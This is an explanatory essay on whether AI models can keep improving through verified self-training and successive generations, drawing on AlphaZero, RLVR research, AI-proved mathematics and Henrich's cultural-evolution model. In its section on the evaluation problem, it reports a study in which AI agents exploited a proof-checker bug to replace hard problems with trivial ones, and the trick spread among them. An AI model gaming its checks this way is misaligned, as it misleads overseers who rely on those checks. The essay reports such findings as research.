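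Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average prediction for the positions earlier simulations reached through a, N is the number of simulations that passed through the current position, n(a) is how many of them chose a, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. Good moves gradually receive more simulations. The share of simulations each move received, written π, is usually a better guide to play than the network's first guess, p.

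The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the prediction v towards the real result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards what the search found. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network something better to learn from. DeepMind also checked each new network as a whole, and used it to generate games only if it won at least 55 per cent of a 400-game match against the current best.

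After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played its first choice without looking ahead. A lead of 400 Elo points means a player should score about ten times as much as the opponent. So even after 40 days of learning from the search, the network still played much better with search than without it.

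AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess, shogi and Go, without the 400-game test. In chess it overtook Stockfish after about four hours, though thousands of specialised chips were generating games in parallel. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could follow a similar cycle, in which extra computation improves a model's answers and training builds that improvement into the next model.

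In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should suppose a sharp divide between Go and general reasoning. The filter arithmetic gives part of an answer, since the rules of Go are a verifier with a false-positive rate of zero. Training with this verifier can still leave weaknesses, because the rules can only be applied to games that are played. In 2023 researchers found that KataGo, a superhuman program that learned mainly from self-play, lost to an odd encircling strategy that a human amateur could carry out but that had seldom, if ever, come up in its own games.

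### Training on verified reasoning

Eric Zelikman and colleagues brought a simple version of this cycle to language models in 2022 with STaR, in which a model trains on its own reasoning when that reasoning reaches the correct answer. For questions the model got wrong, the researchers showed it the answer and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. In every round they retrained the original model instead of the latest one. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, a model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5 per cent with this method and 60 per cent after training on the answers alone. A fine-tuned model about 30 times its size scored 73 per cent.

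STaR's verifier checked only the final answer. On a question with five choices, bad reasoning that ends in a random guess passes one time in five, so the verifier is far more likely to accept bad reasoning than a wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has since become the more common method. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, since training no longer had to depend only on people's preferences. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which each question comes with a known answer. The model writes its reasoning and marks its final answer, and a program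 gives a reward of 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not.

A popular variant, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each a score of

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting any of the eight right.

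Training with an answer key only partly resembles learning without a teacher. The model has to find its own reasoning, but people wrote most of the questions and answers. Self-play methods such as Absolute Zero depend less on people, but they only work for tasks that a computer can check by running code.

A model can judge its own answers, without any outside check, if judging is easier than answering. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. But someone who can't remember when a minor composer was born will find it almost as hard to check a suggested date. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues measured this difference by having models score their own answers and seeing how much accuracy rose when high-scoring answers were favoured. Relative to the room left for improvement, the gain grew with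 the amount of computation used in pretraining. When they trained models on the selected answers, however, the gain nearly vanished after two or three rounds, as we would expect if the remaining errors were ones the model couldn't detect.

### New abilities or sharper ones

Researchers disagree about whether training with checkable rewards teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1, but the original model catches up when both get hundreds of attempts, then the original model could already produce the right answers and training only made them more frequent.

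*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Training roughly doubled the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt (pass@1), from 10.3 to 19.8 per cent. With 64 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 52 per cent and the original 43 per cent. With 256 attempts, they were nearly equal, at 61.4 per cent for the trained model and 61.6 per cent for the original.

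To find the source of the gain, they let the original model write but used the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement in pass@1. Making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35 per cent. The trained model also often wrote "Wait", usually before checking its work. Forcing that word into the original model's text by a fixed rule cut its score from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent, so the benefit depended on when a word was used as well as which word it was.

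The hybrid also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model, though its lead over the original could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not establish that training created reasoning the original model could never produce.

Results at large k also need care because a test that checks only final answers can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 independent random guesses would include the right one for about 23 per cent of problems. Models don't guess at random, but lucky answers may inflate the original model's score most.

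*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the opposing case that training improves small steps the model can already sometimes do, and that these combine into reasoning it did not have before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the problem about 35 per cent of the time. To a user, the ability to solve the whole problem is new, even though training only made existing steps more reliable.

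*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Early in training, the model concentrates on approaches that already work, and the range of problems it can solve may shrink. With longer training, promising but initially rare tokens can become more probable, and the range may grow. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the obstacle as the lack of reward on the problems that most need new reasoning. As its title indicates, its proposed remedy is a curriculum, meaning a planned order of tasks.

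Each round of AlphaGo Zero's training only moved the network towards what a search had just found, but the network eventually played in a style that nobody could have found by sampling its random starting version 256 times. Sharpening can take a system far beyond its starting ability if every round builds on the last one's gains and the check stays reliable. A single training run on a fixed set of questions doesn't test this kind of cumulative improvement.

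### Open problems in mathematics

By late 2026 there was much stronger evidence that checkable work can produce new knowledge. In October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems across most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Only 78 of the 372, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples, which can be easy to check once someone finds them. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced a result for roughly 9 per cent of them, using an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per result.

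A success rate of 9 per cent matters much less in mathematics than in bridge design, because failed attempts waste only computation as long as a reliable check removes them. For 42 per cent of the results, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. This kind of check almost never accepts a false proof, so even an extremely low success rate can yield a trustworthy collection. Proofs in ordinary prose have to be checked by readers. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

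In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. A few years earlier, people mocked the leading models for being unable to multiply numbers reliably.

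Human libraries did not contain these proofs, so the models were not just repeating what people had taught them. The results are less informative about self-training, because the models had learned mathematics from people first. A list of solved problems also doesn't show how much of their skill came from human text, from training on their own verified attempts, or from long searches while solving the problems.

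A proof can also serve as stored computation, because others can build on the result without repeating the work. As djbinder puts it, mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. But someone has to use it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He had no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas, some of them of practical value, once they understood them, unless people prefer to leave the understanding to AI models as well.

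### The evaluation problem

Even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement expresses the original problem. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The bug was in the software around the proof logic, which was itself sound.

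Genewein and colleagues treat such cases as part of a wider "Evaluation Problem". To keep improving, AI systems need plentiful feedback that measures general ability and still works once they surpass the people who would normally judge them. Designers of automatic tests mostly guard against behaviour they expect, but a system under strong pressure to score well will also explore behaviour the tests fail to catch. Without better evaluation, self-improvement may stall or go wrong.

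One proposal is to automate the creation of tests, for example by having one system set problems for another or by making systems compete. Another is to use open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Success at these goals would require general intelligence, but the feedback would be sparse and slow. It is still unclear which of these approaches could work for general ability while keeping the systems safe.

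Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use the verifiable kind. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. These were the first tests in a series they plan to repeat as models improve, so they are weak evidence about what later systems will manage. The result does suggest that success on checkable problems has not automatically carried over to choosing a worthwhile question or recognising an important result. AI research involves both kinds of work. A program can measure whether new code runs faster, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

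People faced this difficulty for most of their history, and their checks were often poor. A farmer who tried a new seed could not easily separate its effect from that of the weather. But the weather did not depend on what the farmer believed, so the errors were largely independent of the ideas under test and tended to average out over many seasons and farms. The farmer's checks were therefore more like the careless verifier in the table, which succeeds slowly, than the strict one, which shares the model's errors and stops at 67 per cent. When one language model judges another's open-ended work, both have usually learned from much the same text, so progress may stall even though the check looks stricter than the farmer's.

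## Whether a closed system of models could keep forming new ideas

A group of models that judge one another's work probably could not keep learning on its own if the models share the same blind spots. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks today's language models cannot keep learning on their own, and poor judgement is only one of his reasons.

### The sealed data centre

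Byrnes starts from the history that Chollet and Yudkowsky argued about. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that people start companies and fly to the Moon without angels to assign the tasks and keep the project on track, whereas language models still need people for this. In an interview early in 2026 with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he turned this contrast into a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data. He predicts that, unlike people, they would not keep inventing knowledge and building on it.

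Another version uses the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" foreseen by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If the geniuses were people, Byrnes would expect to open the doors after the equivalent of 100 years and find new sciences and schools of philosophy. He does not expect this of language models, though he grants they might match whatever people could do in a minute.

Byrnes thinks language models are the wrong kind of learner to gain knowledge without a teacher, but he expects other machines to do it. The human brain shows that some learning method makes this possible, and *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that researchers will eventually find one for computers.

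A closed system of models would face a harder test than humanity did, because people were never cut off from the physical world. A virtual world contains only the physics its programmers put in, so even human geniuses could not discover a new particle there. Mathematics and philosophy are fairer tests, because people can get a long way in them by thinking.

### Imitating someone who learns

Suppose a program learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million rounds. Researchers then train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the program's next move from a record of this whole learning process. They freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks the transformer will not keep improving over the next ten million moves, although the original program would have.

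The program improved by changing its weights. The transformer's weights are now fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary numbers it computes as it processes its input. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could search every possible program, find the learning algorithm and run it. A real predictor is limited to the closest match that fits into a transformer. Byrnes argues that, in the same way, a language model can write like a man called Joe before or after he spends a month studying category theory, but it has not acquired the process by which Joe learned.

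Language models are trained by imitation and also by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and so encourages them to learn during long tasks. Byrnes answers that no training method can get a frozen network to imitate a large learning algorithm, because the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out. This is hard to dispute for millions of steps, but he accepts that a frozen network can imitate a few, and nobody knows how many it takes to form a useful concept.

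Some researchers have trained transformers on the learning histories of other programs and reported that the transformers picked up the ability to learn. Byrnes suspects that the transformers learned only the best strategy those programs had found. He proposes a simple control, which is to cut off the history before the original program has finished improving and see whether the transformer goes on to outperform everything in that history.

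### Notes and long memories

A model with fixed weights can still use its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Byrnes imagines developers who remove linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything that depends on it from a model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in the context window. His "strong prediction" is that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't cover, or take the subject further. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, and the model has to work through this chain again for every token it writes. A student would be just as lost at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and she could read the same material with ease.

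The argument depends on how a transformer is built. Each token passes through a fixed series of layers, and a layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, for this token and earlier ones. A conclusion reached in a late layer can get back to the early layers only as a written token. Critics reply that written reasoning exists to get around this limit. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to a million steps in sequence instead of 100. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to write explanations that its early layers can quickly use, and to try another explanation when one fails.

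Byrnes thinks such explanations are just more textbook material, and that no text could explain eigenvectors to an unprepared model in a single pass through its layers. The two sides disagree about how much a model can get from well-chosen text in a single pass. An experiment could test this, but in early 2026 Byrnes said that nobody had run it.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a more practical approach, in which a model finishes each task by writing short notes that stay in its context window and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, half of them reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the window has room for 50 days of notes. By then a newer model may be available to inherit the notes, shorten them and continue. Developers could train models to write better notes by rewarding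 them for how well a fresh copy of the model performs when given those notes.

Byrnes answers by imagining Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who gets a database of 1,000 textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The first entry he opens is about the safe energy of a laser pulse, but he doesn't know what a laser is. Notes work well for an employer's preferences or the layout of a program because the model already has the concepts it needs to read them. Notes may be enough for most jobs, but not for a new science, which requires concepts the model doesn't yet have.

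### Generations of models

A closed system looks more promising if each model in it corresponds to one human generation. Human knowledge grew over thousands of years even though each person learned for only a few decades, taught their children and died. Similarly, a million copies of one model could each work for a week, and the best of their output could go into training its successor a month later. The successor would then have the new concepts in its weights, where Byrnes says they need to be. Liron suggests a similar arrangement, in which a supervising process takes notes on the model's work and starts another training run every few days.

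Byrnes agrees that such a loop would be real continual learning, whether it trained a successor or updated the same model. This considerably weakens his points about imitation and context windows, since the weights would stay frozen only between rounds. In the interview he also grants that a model with the right background might come up with a new concept, such as schemes, a central idea in modern algebraic geometry, but he denies that it could keep the idea in its context window for months and build on it. In a lineage of models it would not have to, because the next model would start out with the idea. But each step would have to be small enough for one model to complete between training rounds, and human inventors often worked on a single idea for years.

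The harder problem is deciding which ideas to keep. Training on everything a model writes adds nothing, as the arithmetic of sampling temperature showed. Byrnes considers a better version in which the model thinks for a while, produces a finished piece of work and trains only on that. He calls this "not an obviously crazy idea" and thinks it might work a little. But he expects the model will eventually make mistakes, train them into its weights and reason from them to further mistakes.

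Defenders of the lineage reply that scientists turn their notebooks into papers, which others review and eventually condense into textbooks and problem sets. Young scientists learn from these, not from the raw notebooks of a million graduate students. Models could refine their own output in the same way, and could run experiments when a question requires them.

Human science passes on mistakes too, so what matters is how quickly later work removes them. Suppose that each round adds m new mistakes, that every 100 existing mistakes cause another 100g, and that reviewers find and remove a share d of the existing ones. The number of mistakes E then changes as

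Eₖ₊₁ = (1 + g − d)Eₖ + m

If d is greater than g, the total levels off at m/(d − g). With ten new mistakes a round, g = 0.2 and d = 0.3, it settles at 100. If reviewers find only 10 per cent of existing mistakes (d = 0.1), the total grows without limit, by at least 10 per cent a round. Byrnes in effect predicts that mistakes would grow without limit in a closed group of models. This is plausible if the reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes as the writers, but he has no measurements of g or d.

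In mathematics, a proof checker can keep d high. Byrnes objects that people built up mathematics long before proof checkers existed. That difference between people and models doesn't show that a sealed data centre would fail at mathematics, since a proof checker is a program and could be sealed in with the models. His objection is stronger in subjects that have no proof checker. He also thinks that if some check on consequences did keep such a lineage on course, the models would gradually lose the character they got from human text and become more ruthless in pursuing whatever the check rewarded.

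### The abstraction barrier

Even a lineage of models that made no mistakes might run out of ideas if it could only rearrange the concepts people gave it. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. The hypothesis comes from one of them, Alexander Lerchner. He argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because discovering them requires an agent whose experience connects symbols with physical reality. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with an imagined model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onwards. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

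Newton's contemporaries could not have arrived at general relativity either. It took people more than two centuries, many intermediate concepts and much measurement to get from Newton to Einstein. A fairer test of a model would be whether it could take the next step and train a successor that took the one after. Liron similarly objects to critics who demand general relativity from an AI, because almost every human would fail that test too.

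Genewein and colleagues offer two ways round the barrier. The first is to use large, fast groups of models, which might go far beyond human ability even if no single model did. That would help with many problems, but it is unclear whether a group can form concepts that its members cannot. The second is for systems to form concepts directly from sensor data while acting in the world, which would mean opening the sealed data centre and waiting for physical experiments.

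Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, give a more exact account of what a useful new concept is. They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never met mathematics, and asking whether it would come up with "number" by itself and go on using it. No current system does this, they write. A new concept has to pass two tests over a whole family of tasks. It has to save more than it costs:

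length of the concept's definition + total length of solutions with it < total length of solutions without it

It also has to bring some tasks within reach that the system could not solve before with the same amount of searching.

For example, take a concept that needs 200 symbols to define and shortens each solution from 50 symbols to 30. Over five tasks it increases the total from 250 symbols to 350, but over 20 it reduces the total from 1,000 to 800. For the other test, suppose a solution has 12 steps, each chosen from ten operations, which makes a trillion possible sequences. If the solution repeats the same group of three steps four times, and a new concept turns that group into an eleventh operation, the system needs to search only 11⁴, or 14,641, four-step sequences.

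The new concept in this example is only a combination of old ones, but it turns a hopeless search into an easy one. Rearranging concepts is therefore hard to distinguish sharply from inventing them. Cao and Yang acknowledge that a program called DreamCoder already does something like this. It solves programming tasks, stores recurring fragments as new functions and uses them on later tasks, though people supply the tasks and the scoring.

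AlphaZero learned chess purely from self-play. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Lisa Schut and colleagues found chess concepts in it that went beyond human knowledge and taught them to grandmasters. A closed system can therefore form concepts that people lack, at least where the rules fully define the environment and determine who wins.

Cao and Yang see a deeper difficulty, which they call the verifier gap. A concept such as entropy proved useful through theories and machines that nobody could have described before the concept existed. A system that keeps only what raises its present score would discard such concepts. Human science partly avoids this because many researchers follow their curiosity, and Cao and Yang suggest that AI may need populations of explorers that keep apparently useless concepts for a while.

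### Experiments with artificial generations

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning over successive generations helps at all. Their agents were small networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each new generation started from random weights. At first, a new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation at every step, but these opportunities became steadily rarer until it had to act alone. It was rewarded only for doing the task, not for imitation.

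When the task was to learn a sequence of digits, agents that built on a single earlier generation did better than an agent that trained without a break for as long as five generations. On a route-planning task, it took two generations to beat an unbroken run of that length, and later generations added less. Part of the benefit came from starting afresh, because networks that train for a long time tend to get stuck in behaviour they learned early. Resetting part of a single network also helped, and combining resets with generations worked best.

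In another version, the weights stayed fixed and agents learned only through their short-term memory. Training alongside a demonstrator that was too accurate made these agents worse at accumulating knowledge, apparently because they relied on copying. The results support the idea that a lineage can outperform one long-lived learner. But every task had a fixed goal and an exact score, and Cook and colleagues used that score to choose which agent the next generation could watch.

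*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a system closer to the lineage that defenders have in mind. Language models with 1 to 4 billion weights solved mathematics problems, checked one another's answers, stored those that passed and trained on them. On average, they scored 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points higher than the original models. Removing parts of the system showed that the checking mattered most, while training on the stored answers kept the gains building from round to round. But these models had learned their mathematics from people, and better scores on existing kinds of problem do not require new concepts.

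In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that later helped it answer questions without seeing the passage. It got 47 per cent right, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. When it studied many passages in a row, though, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Training each successor model on old and new material together can reduce such forgetting.

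In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) used 56 small simulated worlds with hidden rules to measure how much knowledge is lost in written notes. In one world, an agent had to work out what a set of dials, buttons and lamps did. Even the weakest model reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of its attempts, or lives, when it had a 300-character statement of the rules, and in 0.6 per cent without one. Liu then compared an agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each and passed a 300-character note from one to the next.

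All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight generations, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four lives. Replacing the agent did not itself cause the loss, since a chain that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. When the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier lives, notes of the same 300-character length recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the worlds where it was largest.

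Liu concludes that a note contains only what its writer has worked out, which fits Byrnes's doubts about notes. The remedy fits the lineage reply, because a data centre could easily keep the full records and train successors on them. People seem to lose less when they pass on what they know in messages. In a 2021 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, chains of eight players who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives.

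*TerraLingua* (2026) gave language-model agents more freedom in a simulated world where they could create artifacts and build on each other's. Some populations developed institutions and extended earlier creations, while others collapsed or stopped accumulating. The outcome depended on the combination of ecological pressure, limits on the agents' abilities and shared artifacts. Neither scale nor intelligence alone was enough to keep a population accumulating.

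### What would settle the question

None of these experiments tested whether successive generations of models would reinvent a body of concepts removed from the training data. To do that, developers could train a model without linear algebra and seal it in a data centre with a proof checker and the means to train successors. Filtering out linear algebra would be difficult because it is used throughout physics, statistics and computer graphics. Training only on books that predate linear algebra would avoid this problem, but there are far fewer such books.

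Byrnes would be wrong if later models solved problems that the first model could not solve with the same computation, and did so using concepts built on others the lineage had formed. A single new concept would not be enough, since he already allows for that. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a different training method might have worked. It would be stronger evidence if several designs stopped improving at a similar point and extra computation did not help.

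Staff at the laboratories ran the training behind the mathematical results of late 2026, so the results don't show whether a lineage of models needs people to keep improving. Developers could test this by withdrawing people from one job at a time, such as choosing the problems, filtering the data or rescuing failed training runs, and counting how many rounds the improvement lasts.

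## How the number and variety of minds affects accumulation

The number of models working in each generation, and how much they differ, may affect how far a lineage of models advances. Human culture depended on population size as well as on clever individuals, because many improvements to difficult skills came from lucky errors and occasional experiments. A large population has more chances of producing such an improvement and is more likely to include someone who masters the existing skill well enough to pass it on.

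In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the people of Tierra del Fuego made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. A clever person working alone would probably never invent this method, and a learner who got one detail wrong might end up with a useless arrow. Henrich built a model to find out how many learners a society needs to keep such skills.

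### Henrich's model

In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. A typical copy falls short of the original by α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. The copies also vary, with a spread β, so a few learners end up better than the person they copied.

Henrich describes this variation with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail on the high side. If the curve peaks at m, its average is m + 0.577β, and the chance that one learner's skill is below x is

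exp(−e^(−(x − m)/β))

The chance that all N learners are below x is this expression to the power N, which works out as the same curve with its peak moved up by β ln N. The best learner is therefore expected to be β ln N above the average. The next generation copies that person, and its own average is lower than the model's skill by α − 0.577β. Adding the gain and the loss gives

change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

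Skill grows only if this is positive, which requires N > e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β = 7, the threshold is about 616 people. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the threshold by 2.7. The table shows what happens if a connected population shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, with changes in skill given as multiples of β.

| α/β | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
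|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

The smaller population keeps improving the easiest of the three skills but starts to lose the middle one, although its members are just as intelligent as before. Individuals may occasionally reinvent the lost technique, but it disappears again because too few people can learn it well.

Variety speeds up progress in this model. If α stays the same, 1,000 learners with twice the spread improve as fast as 1.8 million with the original spread, because the rate of improvement rises linearly with the spread, β, but only logarithmically with the number of learners, N.

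### Tasmania

Henrich designed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

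Bone tools are the clearest case of loss. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 about 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared from the record, while stone tools improved somewhat. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 effective learners. He starts from a population of 4,000 and leaves out children, older people and, because men and women did different work, one sex. He also argues that the cold climate can't explain the simple toolkit, since the people of Tierra del Fuego lived somewhere colder and had bows, nets and sewn canoes.

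The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that Tasmanian technology may have been adequate for local conditions. Henrich's *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006) disputed Read's analysis of hunter-gatherer toolkits and offered another. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues criticised the model more broadly in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They accept bone points as the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. They argue that bone points were easy to produce, and that Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and bark canoes. If they are right, the loss doesn't fit the model, which predicts that the hardest skills should go first.

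Vaesen and colleagues also deny that people in small societies generally learn from the best practitioner. Many learn mainly from their parents, and if everyone does, the population effect disappears. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people often learn from a parent first and then from someone more successful. Henrich's original paper already included a version of the model in which only some learners copy the best person, and the threshold stayed the same.

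That version assumes that children lose nothing when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, the number of learners who copy the best person must reach, or nearly reach, the threshold on its own. If only one learner in ten copies the best person, a skill that needed 616 people could need about 6,200. Henrich's mechanism still works, but it depends heavily on how well people recognise who is worth copying, which is the function of a verifier in self-training.

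Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside another explanation, such as environmental risk, and only two of them found that population size mattered. Henrich and colleagues object that several of these studies used census figures for groups in close contact with their neighbours, whereas the model is about everyone who shares information. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test unless someone measures the contact between groups.

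The results are more favourable among farmers and herders. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 groups, those with larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But larger societies also tend to have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith can learn a harder craft than someone who works metal occasionally. Specialisation leaves fewer people practising each craft, so its benefits can't come from a larger N.

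### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of group size from those of climate and specialisation. Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students work in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups made better tools (Science News Explores, *Bigger groups make better tools*). But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups did worse.

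Kempe and Mesoudi found that larger groups also did better with jigsaw puzzles, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*. In *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues taught volunteers to tie complex knots. Skill accumulated much better in chains where each learner could watch five people from the previous generation instead of one.

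The benefit can vanish if learners cannot ignore poor examples. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students make paper planes over eight generations. Flight distance improved by 1.21 metres over the experiment when students saw one plane from the previous generation and by only 0.22 metres when they had to study two, but it fell by 0.23 metres when they had to study four. The larger groups produced better planes at the start, but students copied them less accurately, which in Henrich's terms means that a larger N increased α. This may be because they had too much to remember.

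Constant contact can also make everyone work on the same idea. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had volunteers develop a virtual remedy for a virus. When participants could always see everyone's solutions in their group, none discovered the most complex remedies, according to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016). When they could see only a subgroup's solutions, 58 per cent succeeded. Separate subgroups had time to develop different approaches, which people could later combine.

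Groups also duplicate work. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, used a game in which players combined simple items into tools and tools into more advanced tools. A player's attempt had a 45 per cent chance of being new to the group in pairs and a 34 per cent chance in groups of four. Individuals who returned for four sessions on different days, with a record of their own discoveries, did better than chains or groups with the same total time. By the fourth session they needed 3.2 minutes to rebuild their earlier tools, while a newcomer at the end of a chain needed 8.7 minutes to rebuild someone else's.

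People die, so humanity could never rely on one person working for a thousand years. Derex and colleagues think populations are valuable partly because they get around this limit. A machine that keeps its memory may not have this limit, so one long-running system might do some of the work that took people many generations.

### A million copies of one model

Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, so α is zero for everything the weights contain. A single stored copy preserves a skill, so a lineage of models can't suffer a loss like Tasmania's if developers keep the old weights. A successor trained on an earlier model's written output could still lack some of that model's knowledge, but developers could go back to the earlier model.

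However, exact copying also makes β zero, and if α and β are both zero, Henrich's equation gives no improvement for any N. Copies become useful when they try different things, for example because the sampling rule picks different tokens. A higher sampling temperature makes the attempts more varied, which raises β, but beyond some point it also makes them worse on average, which raises α.

Suppose a million copies each propose a design, the quality of the designs follows a bell curve, and 90 per cent of the variance comes from something all the copies share, such as the same gap in their training data. The shared part raises or lowers every design equally, so only the other 10 per cent makes some designs better than others. If the designs were independent, the best of the million would be expected to beat the average by 4.86 standard deviations. With the shared part, the expected lead is √0.1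 × 4.86, or about 1.54 standard deviations, which is about the same as for the best of ten independent designs.

Recent measurements suggest that different language models give similar answers. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver. Neither asking the same model repeatedly nor using models from several companies produced much variety.

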